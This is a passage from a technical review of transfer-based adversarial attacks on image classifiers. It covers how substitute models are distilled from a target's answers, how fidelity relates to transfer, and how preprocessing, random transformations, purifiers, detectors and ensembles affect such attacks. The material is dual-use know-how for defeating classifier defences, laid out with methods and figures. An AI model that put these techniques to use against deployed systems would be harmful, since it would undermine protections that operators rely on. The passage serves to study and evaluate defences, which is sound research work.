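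These cosines can be small and still useful. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so 0.1 is well above chance. If we treat the loss as linear over the whole step, which is only roughly true, a cosine of 0.1 means the step must be ten times as long as one along the target's own gradient. For an undefended classifier that a direct change of l2 length 0.1 can fool, the substitute's step would have length 1.0, which is within the 1.74 that a limit of 8/255 allows. For a target that already needs a change of 1.0, the step would have length 10, so the same substitute is useless. The size of the target's own gradient, which the attacker can't control, therefore matters as well as the angle.

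The experiments in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* fit this account. Targets and substitutes learned to tell handwritten eights from nines using separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker made no queries. The more closely a substitute's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to a direct one. Among models of the same type, those with stronger regularisation, which kept them simpler and smoother, made better substitutes on average. This held even when the substitutes learned from only a fifth of their data.

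A pipeline that rounds its input has a zero gradient, so the cosine between its gradient and the substitute's is undefined. The substitute then has to match how the pipeline's output changes over a step the same size as the attack's, which an outsider can measure only by submitting images.

### How close learned copies come

Jagielski and colleagues also measured how much of a substitute's behaviour comes from chance. Using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they labelled a training set with a target's answers and trained ten copies on it, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the images. The copies agreed on 93.4% of test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples crafted on the target with FGSM at 25/255, and 60.2% of random noise images. Giving the copies the target's starting weights and image order raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6%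 and 65.7%. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to small variations in how graphics processors do arithmetic.

The copies disagree with one another on about one clean image in 15 and one adversarial example in three. In these cases, the target's answers on the training set don't determine what the substitute will do. Adversarial examples matter most to the attacker, but they are among the images on which the substitute is least reliable.

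Foerster and colleagues cite 93.4% as the maximum fidelity that a copy reached in this experiment. It is a figure for one dataset and one modest target with about 90% accuracy, and it isn't a general ceiling. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports 96.84% on CIFAR-10 after 45,000 hard-label queries. The same paper separates the images that the target classified correctly from those it got wrong. Each substitute here had its target's architecture and learned from 45,000 of the original training images:

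| Target | Target's accuracy | Agreement where the target is right | Agreement where the target is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 93.61% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet | 97.14% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

The substitute in the middle row started from ImageNet weights, which its target didn't have, and reached 96.67% accuracy, three points above the target. Despite an overall fidelity of 93.50%, it was a poor copy, because it repeated only about a fifth of the target's mistakes.

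*Attackers Can Do Better* concludes that the target's accuracy limits the fidelity of any substitute. This is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. In the paper's own results, a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet has a fidelity of 91.95%, slightly above the target's accuracy of 91.76%. This limit matters less to the attacker than the fact that substitutes copy the target's wrong answers in particular badly, because an adversarial example is an image that the target gets wrong. However, natural mistakes aren't adversarial examples, so these percentages don't translate into transfer success rates.

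### Whether closer copies transfer better

The most direct test comes from Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Army of Thieves*. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-34, with a budget of 30,000 hard-label queries on ImageNet photographs. They trained five substitutes with different architectures on the answers, then crafted PGD examples on each with a limit of 8/255:

| Substitute | Best agreement on clean test images | Transfer success rate |
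|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 87.12% | 54.81% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.30% | 71.64% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80.62% | 52.41% |
| ResNet (the target's architecture) | 75.33% | 97.64% |
| AlexNet | 64.31% | 59.66% |

The second column doesn't fall from top to bottom, as it would if agreement predicted transfer. The rank correlation is −0.3, which means little with five models. EfficientNet agreed with the target most often but did worse than AlexNet, which agreed least. Jindal and colleagues conclude that EfficientNet and MobileNet generalise well but aren't valid copies, because their decision boundaries differ from the target's.

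Sharing the target's architecture evidently helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. Jindal and colleagues also list two versions of an older attack, ActiveThief. The ActiveThief substitutes had the target's architecture and about the same agreement with the target as Jindal and colleagues' own ResNet (75.26% and 75.71%), but they transferred at 63.56% and 57.44%. Taken at face value, these figures show a 40-point gap in transfer between substitutes with the same architecture and about the same clean fidelity. The ActiveThief transfer figures come from another paper, though, so some of the gap may be due to a difference in set-up.

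Fidelity also can't fully determine how well adversarial examples transfer, because agreement is symmetrical and transfer isn't. On any fixed set of images, g agrees with S exactly as often as S agrees with g. But when Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, crafted examples on several fully trained ImageNet networks with a perturbation limit of 0.05, those from GoogLeNet reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy to 21.79%, while those from MobileNetV2 reduced GoogLeNet's to 34.33%.

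Their main result is that a worse classifier can be a better substitute. On CIFAR-10, they saved each substitute at many points during training and used each saved version to attack separately trained targets, without querying the targets. By their definition, a partly trained network has a higher loss on held-out images than the finished one. With the momentum method, attacks from a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced another ResNet-18's accuracy to 15.63%, while attacks from the most effective partly trained version reduced it to 2.23%.

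Gradient alignment explains some of this. It rose sharply after the 30th pass through the training data, just as transfer improved, but it often stayed high later, when transfer had worsened again. Miller and Vosoughi identify the curvature of the substitute's loss as the other factor. Curvature was lowest at about the point where transfer was best. On a sharply curved loss, an iterative attack can climb to a peak that exists only on the substitute. A regression on alignment and curvature, controlling for architecture, explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack. Stopping early no longer helped when both networks had undergone effective adversarial training, so it may not help against a target trained this way.

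Later work also links smoothness to transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compares ways of training substitutes on CIFAR-10. Substitutes trained for smoothness did best, even when another substitute had been trained exactly as the target was. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) adjusts a substitute to match the outputs of other models. This shrinks the substitute's loss gradients on clean and noisy ImageNet images, and especially on PGD-perturbed ones. The paper uses this smoothing to explain why the adjusted substitute's adversarial examples transfer better.

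Training on any model's probabilities may smooth the substitute, so some of the improvement in transfer from distillation may have nothing to do with resembling the target. One could check by training a second substitute on the outputs of an unrelated classifier for the same task. If the second substitute's adversarial examples fooled the target just as often, the target's outputs would have contributed little beyond smoothing.

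In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) made substitutes and targets about as similar as possible without copying the weights. They trained 102 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, images and procedure, changing only the random starting weights. Two served as substitutes and the other 100 as targets. On each substitute, they crafted 100 adversarial examples for each of 100 images. They paired each example with the one made on the other substitute from the same image with the same attack settings, then checked whether both had the same outcome on each target.

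The targets agreed on whether an example fooled them in 80% of untargeted cases and 82% of targeted ones, but much of this agreement came from examples that fooled none of them. When Katzir and Elovici left those examples out, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. They conclude that nobody can predict whether a given example will fool a given target without knowing the target's weights, and that transfer is therefore much less of a threat than people think.

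The first conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. The attack moves along the substitute's decision boundary and leaves its examples very close to it, where small differences between the networks determine whether the target is fooled. In the two-pixel example, the step of 1.1 ends only 0.1 past the boundary. If the target's boundary were at x₁ = −0.2, that step would fail but a step of 1.5 would succeed. PGD normally moves as far as the limit allows, and the Carlini-Wagner attack can require a margin through κ. The second conclusion applies to an attacker who has one attempt and must succeed, whereas a researcher testing a defence submits hundreds of examples to measure the success rate.

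### Why transfer scores are hard to compare

Oliynyk collected the attack settings of 12 papers on model copying that report transfer. Most used FGSM or PGD, but their limits on pixel changes ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, or from under 3 brightness levels to about 230. Oliynyk warns that the limit may affect the transfer score more than the copying method does, and suggests comparing methods by accuracy and fidelity instead. Those measures are well defined and suit research on theft, but research on adversarial examples needs to measure transfer, which they don't do, even though transfer tests are badly standardised.

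Papers also use different denominators for the transfer success rate. Suppose an attacker starts with 1,000 images and finds adversarial examples that fool the substitute for 500 of them, and 400 of those also fool the target. The rate is 80% if we divide by the 500 examples that fooled the substitute, or 40% if we divide by all 1,000 images. Shi and colleagues use the first definition, the probability that the target is wrong given that the substitute is wrong. A weak attack that succeeds only on easy images can score well by this definition.

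Another complication is that a simple count of wrong answers includes images the target misclassified before the attack. In Jindal and colleagues' results, the target classified 0.6% of the ResNet examples correctly, an error rate of 99.4%, but the reported transfer rate is 97.64%. For DenseNet, the error rate is 75.57% and the transfer rate is 71.64%.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this by using 500 images that every substitute and every target classifies correctly before the attack. Such images are probably easier than average to classify and harder to attack. To avoid overestimating transfer, the paper also makes the common test, an untargeted attack at 16/255, stricter by using targeted attacks at 16/255 and, as a deliberately severe test, at 4/255. The choice of test can change the score a great deal. In one of Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 experiments,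 the same examples transferred 36% of the time by the untargeted count and 23% by the targeted one.

Testing against too narrow a range of substitutes can also mislead, usually by making the defence look stronger than it is. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarially trained ImageNet networks held up well against examples from ordinary substitutes but were surprisingly fragile against examples from other adversarially trained networks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimates the effect of giving the attacker the option of a defended substitute as well as an undefended one. The expected loss of accuracy grew by a factor of 3.73 on CIFAR-10, from roughly 4.6 points to 17.2, and by a factor of 2.15 on ImageNet.

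Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers on transfer attacks, found no standard framework for evaluating the attacks, and proposed a benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Until researchers agree on a benchmark, a transfer success rate is most informative when compared with others from the same paper, obtained with the same images, limit and attack.

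This evidence does not establish a fidelity threshold for a successful attack. In two cases with 75% clean agreement, transfer was 98% and 57%, and in another with 87% agreement, it was 55%. Transfer was complete for Jagielski and colleagues' near-exact copies, which had at least 99.31% agreement, but those copies reproduced the targets' weights as well as their labels, which nobody can do for a full pipeline.

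A researcher who controls the pipeline doesn't need a fidelity threshold, because submitting the adversarial examples measures transfer directly. With 500 examples, the margin of error is at most about 4 percentage points. A low transfer rate always means that the substitute is wrong about the images under attack, since every example that fools the substitute but not the pipeline is an image on which the two disagree. A low rate is still harder to interpret than a high one, because it doesn't show whether a better substitute would have found examples that work.

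## How each stage of a pipeline changes the copying

A pipeline stage can interfere with a substitute attack both when the pipeline labels the attacker's training images and when the attacker submits the finished adversarial examples. Mild JPEG compression, for example, changes few labels on ordinary photographs, so an attacker may train an accurate substitute that has learned nothing about the compression. The compression may then remove much of the perturbation from the adversarial examples.

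### Fixed preprocessing

Suppose a pipeline replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. Adding d to one pixel and subtracting d from the other leaves the average unchanged, so the pipeline's output can't change. A substitute that takes the two pixels separately may respond to the difference between them, but any part of the perturbation that changes only this difference has no effect on the pipeline.

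How much of its effect the attack loses depends on the norm used to limit its size. Suppose the substitute's score rises by 3 for each unit added to the first pixel and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. Its gradient, (3, −1), has a cosine of 0.45 with (1, 1), the only direction that changes the pipeline's average, so an l2 attack keeps 45% of its effect. Under an l-infinity limit, FGSM adds ε to the first pixel and subtracts ε from the second, so the average doesn't change.

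The pipeline averages neighbouring pixels, but labels on ordinary photographs barely constrain how the substitute responds to differences between them, because neighbouring pixels usually have nearly equal values. The attacker could submit images with opposite changes added to neighbouring pixels, and training on the unchanged labels would make the substitute ignore such changes. But this takes extra queries, and the attacker doesn't know that the pipeline averages pixels.

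Real preprocessing can discard far more. Resizing an image from 1,024×1,024 to 224×224 reduces each colour channel from 1,048,576 values to 50,176. The usual resizing methods are linear, so at least 95% of the independent directions in which an attacker could change the original have no effect on the resized image.

Some defenders deliberately compress images or round their pixel values. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) lists JPEG compression and reduced colour depth among the alternatives to adversarial training, which requires a lot of computation. Such stages work well against an attacker who ignores them. *MissClick* (2026) tests adversarial screenshots on two models that locate items on a computer screen. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the success rate of untargeted attacks from 75.07% to below 21% on one model and from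 72.93% to below 17% on the other. The paper warns that these results don't establish robustness against an attack optimised through the preprocessing.

The shape of the perturbation also matters. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) used four query-based attacks to make a classifier label pictures of cats as dogs, then compressed the results as JPEGs. Depending on the attack, only 1.33% to 18.67% of the examples lost less than 0.05 of the classifier's confidence in "dog". This test is strict, because an example can lose more than that and still work. The two attacks that did best make coarse perturbations, one by blurring its estimated gradients and the other by changing large squares. Coarse perturbations change neighbouring pixels together, and averaging preserves that kind of change.

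### Identifying the preprocessor

Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker ignores a fixed preprocessing stage. Their attacker identifies the preprocessor and then queries the pipeline directly, without distilling a substitute. An attack computed on a substitute can also waste its perturbation on changes that the preprocessor removes.

The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on 224×224 ImageNet images. The researchers attacked 1,000 test images with 5,000 hard-label queries each, and measured the mean l2 distance between the original and the adversarial image at the size the attacker submits. The table gives their untargeted results for HopSkipJump, an attack that estimates a gradient from the labels of many randomly perturbed copies:

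| Preprocessor | Attack ignores it | Attack uses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Rounding to 4 bits per value | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |
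| SwinIR, a neural denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

The last two rows used other image sizes, so they aren't comparable with the rest. The table shows results for the best attack settings the researchers found. The rise from 3.7 to 28.5 in their introduction matches their result for nearest-pixel resizing with HopSkipJump's default settings. Tuning lowers the 28.5 to 16.5. The claim of a sevenfold loss still holds, because the tuned attack on bilinear resizing is seven times worse than the attack on the classifier alone.

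Part of the rise comes from how distance is measured. A distance of 3.6 over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image is a typical change of about 2.4 brightness levels per value. A distance of 16.5 over the 3,145,728 values of a 1,024×1,024 image is also about 2.4 levels. So with nearest-pixel resizing, which keeps one pixel from each block and drops the others, the attack changes each pixel by about as much as before but changes 21 times as many, most of which are dropped. Under an l-infinity limit, the changes to dropped pixels would not have added to the distance. Cropping has a similar effect. The image is 14% wider than the part the classifier receives, and ignoring the crop raised the distance by 8% to 16% across the attacks. Bilinear resizing makes the attack itself less effective, raising the typical change to about 3.7 levels per value, probably because blending neighbouring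 pixels cancels random noise.

To get around a crop or resize, the attacker submits images already at the classifier's size, finds an adversarial example there, and then computes the smallest change to the full-size original that produces it. If the matrix M describes the resizing, this change is

δ = M⁺(x′ − M x),

where x is the original image, x′ is the small adversarial image and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which gives the smallest solution. In the averaging example, raising the average by s this way means raising both pixels by s.

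Rounding and JPEG need another method because their outputs are discrete. The attacker passes each query through the preprocessor before submitting it, so that no two queries differ only in ways the pipeline ignores, and then carries the estimated gradient back through a differentiable version of the stage. With 4-bit rounding and JPEG, this attack needed smaller changes to the image than the attack on the bare classifier did, so a fixed stage can make a pipeline easier to fool once the attacker knows about it. The rounding result may occur because values rounded to 4 bits are 17 brightness levels apart, so a small change that crosses a rounding threshold reaches the classifier as a jump of 17 levels.

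Recovery is less complete when the pipeline chains several stages. For resizing, cropping and JPEG in sequence, a targeted attack needed a distance of 283.1 without knowledge of the stages and 153.7 with it. Even with 50,000 queries per image, attacks that ignored a resize or JPEG stage never caught up with attacks that accounted for it.

The attacker identifies the preprocessing stage by testing candidates from a list. Sitawarin and colleagues first find two images that differ by one brightness level in one value but get different labels. For each candidate, they then alter both images in ways that candidate would erase. If the candidate is right, neither label can change; otherwise, at least one probably will. On ImageNet models this took an average of 52 queries for a centre crop, 70 for a JPEG setting and 632 for an arbitrary resize, but only about 49 for a resize in common use. The method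 works only if the true stage is on the list, which excludes a purifier with secret weights, and if the answers don't vary at random.

### Transferred examples and the wrong preprocessing

Ordinary preprocessing weakens transferred examples much less than it weakens these query attacks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that many tests of transfer feed adversarial examples straight into the target, without its usual resizing and cropping. They crafted examples on a public ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. When they restored each target's preprocessing, the targets' average accuracy on these examples rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. The targets classify all the original images correctly, so the transfer success rate fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, or by about an eighth.

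This loss is much smaller than those in the resizing experiments above, for two likely reasons. First, standard preprocessing, such as resizing to 256×256 and cropping to the central 224×224, keeps most of the image. Second, the perturbation follows a network's gradient, while HopSkipJump relies on random noise, most of which a strong resize removes.

A stage that selects part of the image can harm the attack much more. A face recognition system first finds the face and crops to it, then compares the crop with known faces. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, gave the attacker the exact recognition model and varied only the preprocessing, on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. One attack succeeded every time when it used the same face finder as the system, CenterFace. The same adversarial examples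 succeeded only 22% of the time when the system used OpenCV's face finder. When the attacker's and the system's face finders cropped similarly, as RetinaFace and YOLO do, the examples worked almost every time. The resizing method made little difference, perhaps because these attacks already optimised their perturbations through a resize.

Croft and colleagues then optimised each perturbation over nine randomly chosen crops and resizes at once. This raised one attack's success against the OpenCV system from 66% to 90% for examples that originally used the MTCNN face finder. They also found that the perturbation moves the crop. When the system located the face again in the adversarial image, the new crop overlapped the old one by 93% to 94%, and two of the three attacks became clearly weaker. The main experiments kept the crop from the original photograph, so their success rates are probably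 somewhat too high.

### Random transformations

A random stage makes the labels noisy, but the substitute only has to learn how often the pipeline gives each answer, not what each random sequence of transformations does. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tests a version of Barrage of Random Transforms that applies ten of 25 transformations. If the order is random, as Mahmood and colleagues describe, there are about 12 trillion possible sequences, before counting each transformation's random settings.

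One way to reduce the noise is to submit each image several times and keep the commonest label. Suppose there are two possible labels and the commoner one appears with probability 0.60. The probability that it wins a vote of five queries is

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The attacker has used five times as many queries to gain eight percentage points. A majority vote over 25 queries returns the more common label with probability of about 0.85, and reaching 0.95 takes about 65 queries. For an image nearer the boundary, where the more common label has probability 0.51, reaching 0.95 takes about 6,800.

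Voting also discards information, because a vote of 3 to 2 and a vote of 5 to 0 produce the same label. An attacker who trains on all five labels separately keeps the difference. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss is pₖ − qₖ, as before, but qₖ is now on average the frequency with which the pipeline returns class k. A random pipeline that returns hard labels therefore gradually reveals probabilities, which a fixed one never does. These aren't the classifier's own probabilities, but they show which images are close to a boundary.

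Studies of unreliable labels reach different conclusions about whether to repeat queries. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017), which studies crowd workers, finds that labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer examples several times if examples are cheap, labels are expensive and the workers are good enough. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) reports that voting over repeated labels always gave faster training and similar or better peak performance. The attacker's situation is closer to the one in the 2017 paper, since new images are easy to get and queries are limited. However, neither paper involved copying a classifier, and labels may be too unreliable for the 2017 result to apply when an image's most common label appears only 60% of the time.

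*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) does study copying under noise. It proves that, with two classes, random errors can't stop an attacker who repeats queries as long as the error rate ρ stays below one half everywhere. If copying takes q queries without noise, then

(8 / (1 − 2ρ)²) · q · ln(q/δ)

queries are enough with noise, where δ is a small allowed probability of failure. The authors describe the extra cost as logarithmic, but the factor in front is already 200 when ρ is 0.4. Methods built for noise do better than this bound. To copy a linear classifier of digits, the paper needed 900 queries without noise, and 36,546 with another algorithm when 40% of the labels were wrong, about 41 times as many.

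The guarantee assumes that error probabilities stay away from one half, but a random transformation causes most disagreement near the boundary, where the probabilities approach one half. The same paper tests something closer to this, a server that draws a slightly different linear classifier for every query. Algorithms that chose each query to narrow down the boundary failed to recover the model, but a simpler learner that didn't choose its queries this way succeeded. Similarly, a substitute may work better against random pipelines than a direct hard-label attack, because training averages over thousands of labels while a direct attack depends on a few around one image. Sitawarin and colleagues say small amounts of random noise can impede direct hard-label attacks.

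The pipeline also makes a new random draw each time the finished adversarial example is submitted. An example that fools the pipeline on 60% of submissions will fool it at least once in three submissions 94% of the time. A test of the defence should therefore state whether it allows one submission per example or several.

### Purifiers

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that purifiers that add noise to an image and remove it with a diffusion model can move nearby images closer together or further apart, depending on whether the purifier's random draws are fixed. With the draws fixed, a neighbourhood of CIFAR-10 images with an l2 radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24. When the draws varied, as they do in normal use, the radius grew to 3.28. The common description of a purifier as mapping many nearby images to almost the same clean one therefore fits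 the fixed-draw result but not the result for normal use. If a purifier does fit that description, small changes to a training image rarely change its label, and the purifier shrinks the attacker's perturbation before it reaches the classifier.

The purified image isn't close to the clean image, either. One such purifier moved adversarial images from an l2 distance of 1.08 from the original to 3.64. Its internal randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as differences between nearby inputs did. For an attacker collecting labels, this kind of purifier is therefore also a random transformation, and the arithmetic of noisy labels applies to it.

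Liu and Wei attribute part of the measured robustness of diffusion purifiers to randomness that spoils the attacker's gradients, and part to compression of the image. Published estimates of accuracy under attack for DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, fell from 70.64% to about 46% with better gradients, and to 16.8% when the evaluation controlled the random draws. Gradients computed on a substitute avoid the randomness because they don't pass through the purifier. The compression still affects the attack because it changes what the classifier receives. It mainly affects changes that make an image look less natural and largely preserves differences between natural images, so the attacker needs a substitute whose perturbations resemble those differences. Hashemi and colleagues include an older purifier, Defense-GAN, in their experiments.

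### Detectors

A detector withholds class labels from the attacker, so if it rejects 30% of 10,000 queries, the attacker gets 7,000 labels. The missing labels are unlikely to be a random sample, because detectors reject images that look perturbed, and those are the images for which the attacker most needs the pipeline's output. Mahmood and colleagues measured this shortage of labels on real defences.

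The attacker can still learn from refusals by treating them as an extra class, so that a substitute for a ten-class pipeline has eleven outputs. An adversarial example must then raise the score of a wrong class above the scores of both the correct class and the refusal class. If the attacker discards the refusals instead, the substitute assigns an ordinary class even to inputs the pipeline would refuse, and the pipeline may refuse many of the resulting adversarial examples. SafetyNet, one of the defences in Hashemi and colleagues' experiments, has a detector that can refuse inputs.

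How much a detector matters at submission depends on the perturbation. Panebianco and colleagues trained simple detectors on the frequency patterns of images from their four attacks. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the detectors scored 0.96 on the attack that changes large squares and 0.50 on the one that blurs its gradients. Both attacks had survived JPEG compression comparatively well, so passing one stage is weak evidence of passing another. None of the four attacks crafts its examples on a distilled substitute, and a detector trained on their images might do better or worse on images crafted that way.

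### Ensembles

An ensemble returns a combined answer, and the substitute learns to copy that answer without learning each member's individual output. If the pipeline returns the average of its members' scores, a small change in any member's score changes the output. If it takes a majority vote and returns a hard label, the attacker can't see that a perturbation has already fooled two of five members.

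The same voting arithmetic applies to the attack. If an adversarial example fools each of five classifiers independently with probability 0.60, it fools a majority with probability 0.68. At 0.40 each, it fools a majority with probability 0.32. A pipeline that refuses to answer unless all five agree would, at 0.60 each, accept a wrong answer with probability at most 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. These figures assume that the classifiers fail independently. Models trained for the same task often share weaknesses, so this assumption makes the unanimous pipeline look safer than it is. A substitute trained on the ensemble's answers may also favour perturbations that fool several members together, because only those change the ensemble's label.

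### Copying one stage or the whole pipeline

An attacker who can see a stage's output can copy that stage alone. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, did this with a camera's image processor, which turns raw sensor readings into a colour image. They distilled only the processor, training a network to reproduce its output images, then placed this network in front of a classifier whose weights they knew and ran PGD through both.

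The researchers' first copy of the processor produced images that looked right, but its gradients often weren't good enough. They improved it by perturbing the images they meant to attack, running the perturbed images through the real processor and training the copy further on the results. Attacks using the improved copy produced a chosen wrong class 93.5% of the time on one commercial processor and 94.4% on another.

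The same experiment also tested the effect of changing the processor while keeping the classifier the same. Examples made for one of these two processors fooled the classifier behind the other only 28.4% of the time in one direction and 34.3% in the other. As in the face recognition tests, having the right classifier wasn't enough.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* also trains networks to imitate individual transformations, and reports a mean squared error per pixel below 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, that allows a typical error of up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, while the attack's limit was 16 levels. An imitation can therefore meet this standard and still get the effect of a perturbation wrong. The copy needs to change as the real stage does when the input changes slightly, so Phan and colleagues trained theirs on perturbed images.

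An attacker who copies only one stage learns much more from each query, because it returns a whole image instead of a label. The attacker can also use the exact classifier instead of a copy. But Phan and colleagues' attacker had the processor's output and the classifier's weights, and someone outside a defended pipeline normally has neither. Sitawarin and colleagues' attacker needs only labels, but can identify only stages on a list of candidates. In a pipeline with a secret purifier, a random transformation and a vote, copying each stage separately would require access to each one, and errors in the copies could add up.

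Distilling the whole pipeline avoids both problems, but a single network must then learn everything from the pipeline's final outputs. This includes learning which changes to an image don't affect those outputs, and ordinary images provide little information about this.

An attacker who has identified a resize t can combine the approaches by building t into the substitute, as g(x) = h(t(x)), and training only the network h on the pipeline's labels. The substitute then ignores the same directions as the resize, and h only has to learn the rest of the pipeline's behavior from the labels. But if the attacker guesses wrong and t crops away a border that the real pipeline keeps, the substitute can never respond to those pixels, however many labels the attacker collects.

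## Stochastic substitute training: an experiment on four defences

In 2018, Hashemi and colleagues distilled entire defended systems into substitutes, without building in any known stage of those systems. Their attacker submits noisy copies of the images to be attacked to learn which small changes affect the system's output. They call this method stochastic substitute training. It is an early and fairly direct test of attacking a defended classifier through a distilled substitute, although their attacker gets more help from the target than most black-box attackers do.

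### What the noise adds

The attacker takes a set of images, adds random noise of several sizes, submits the noisy copies and records the target's logits. The substitute trains on the same noisy copies with the loss

L = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ (Zₖ(xᵢ + rᵢ) − zₖ(xᵢ + rᵢ))²,

where N is the number of noisy images, K the number of classes, rᵢ the noise added to image xᵢ, and Z and z the logits of the target and the substitute. Hashemi and colleagues chose logits because rounding can hide the effect of slight noise on probabilities.

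Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, show that noise makes this kind of loss compare gradients as well as outputs. If the noise is Gaussian with a small standard deviation σ, the expected squared error for one logit at x is approximately

(Z(x) − z(x))² + σ² ‖∇Z(x) − ∇z(x)‖².

In the earlier two-pixel example, the target's score is x₁ and the bad substitute's is x₂. At (1, 1) both scores are 1, so training on that image alone has no error to correct. When noise r is added to the image, the scores differ by r₁ − r₂, and the expected squared error is 2σ². The formula gives the same value, since the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training can remove this error only by making the substitute respond to x₁ instead of x₂.

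An attacker needs larger noise against a target that masks its gradients. Suppose the target's logit rises like a staircase as one pixel gets brighter, with steps 0.1 wide. Noise of ±0.02 rarely leaves the step, so the substitute learns a flat line. Noise of ±0.2 crosses several steps, and a smooth function fitted to the results has roughly the staircase's average slope, which PGD can follow. Hashemi and colleagues give a different reason for mixing noise sizes, which is that the attacker doesn't know how robust the target is. They say too little noise leads to perturbations that fail, and too much leads to ones larger than necessary.

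It isn't clear how well this works on large images. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) argues that a model learns little from Gaussian noise on high-dimensional data, because most random directions lead away from realistic images. This matters less to an attacker, whose perturbations may lead away from realistic images too. But random noise typically has only 1/√n of its length along any one direction in n dimensions. This fraction is 3.6% for an MNIST digit, 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a 224×224 colour image, so larger images probably need many more noisy copies.

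Hashemi and colleagues tested the effect of noise on an undefended MNIST classifier. They made 2,100 copies of each of 100 test digits and trained one substitute on noisy copies and another on unchanged ones. The adversarial perturbations had a mean l2 size of 1.57 with the noise-trained substitute and 3.10 with the other. A direct Carlini-Wagner attack using the target's weights needed 1.25. If the earlier rule about gradient angles held all the way to the boundary, these sizes would correspond to cosines of about 0.80 with noise and 0.40 without.

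The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of noise, because the first substitute learned from 210,000 different images and the second from only 100, each repeated 2,100 times. An attacker who had that many queries and didn't use noise would have submitted other images of digits instead of repeating the same 100.

### The target's part in the crafting

After training, the attack minimises a Carlini-Wagner objective on the substitute. Here c multiplies the size of the change, the reverse of the convention given earlier. At every step, the attack submits the current image to the target. Until an image succeeds, it lowers c to allow larger changes. After a success, it raises c to look for a smaller change that also works. It then restarts with a larger margin κ.

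These success rates therefore aren't transfer success rates in the usual sense. With three runs of 300 steps, the attacker can submit up to 900 versions of an image and needs only one to succeed. The attacker uses the substitute to choose the direction of each step, and the target's responses to determine how far to go and when to stop. This feedback can compensate for small errors in the substitute's decision boundary.

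The attacker also trains the substitute on the images under attack. In most of the tests, the training set consisted of seven or eight noisy copies of each of the 10,000 test images, and the attack then used the first 100 or so of those images. This is reasonable for a researcher testing a defence, but the results don't show how well the substitute would work on images outside its training set.

The table compares the method with two older attacks that Hashemi and colleagues ran themselves. One is the 2016 loop, which uses hard labels and a single FGSM step. The other, ensemble transfer, crafts examples on four ordinary networks at once and never queries the target for training. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean l2 size of the change, and for the older attacks it shows the best rate at any setting tried:

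| Defence | Stochastic substitute training | 2016 loop | Ensemble transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature nullification | 100%, 2.13 | 47%, 5.15 | 93%, 6.31 |
| Thermometer encoding | 100%, 2.79 | 69%, 13.12 | 39%, 7.47 |
| SafetyNet | 98%, 3.37 | 0% | 17%, 5.58 |
| Defense-GAN | 80%, 4.00 | 7%, 6.25 | 18%, 6.33 |

The new method does best in every row, usually with much smaller changes. However, it differs from the 2016 loop in at least four ways: it has access to logits, uses noisy copies of the attacked images, takes many steps and checks them against the target. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these advantages contributes.

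### Random feature nullification and thermometer encoding

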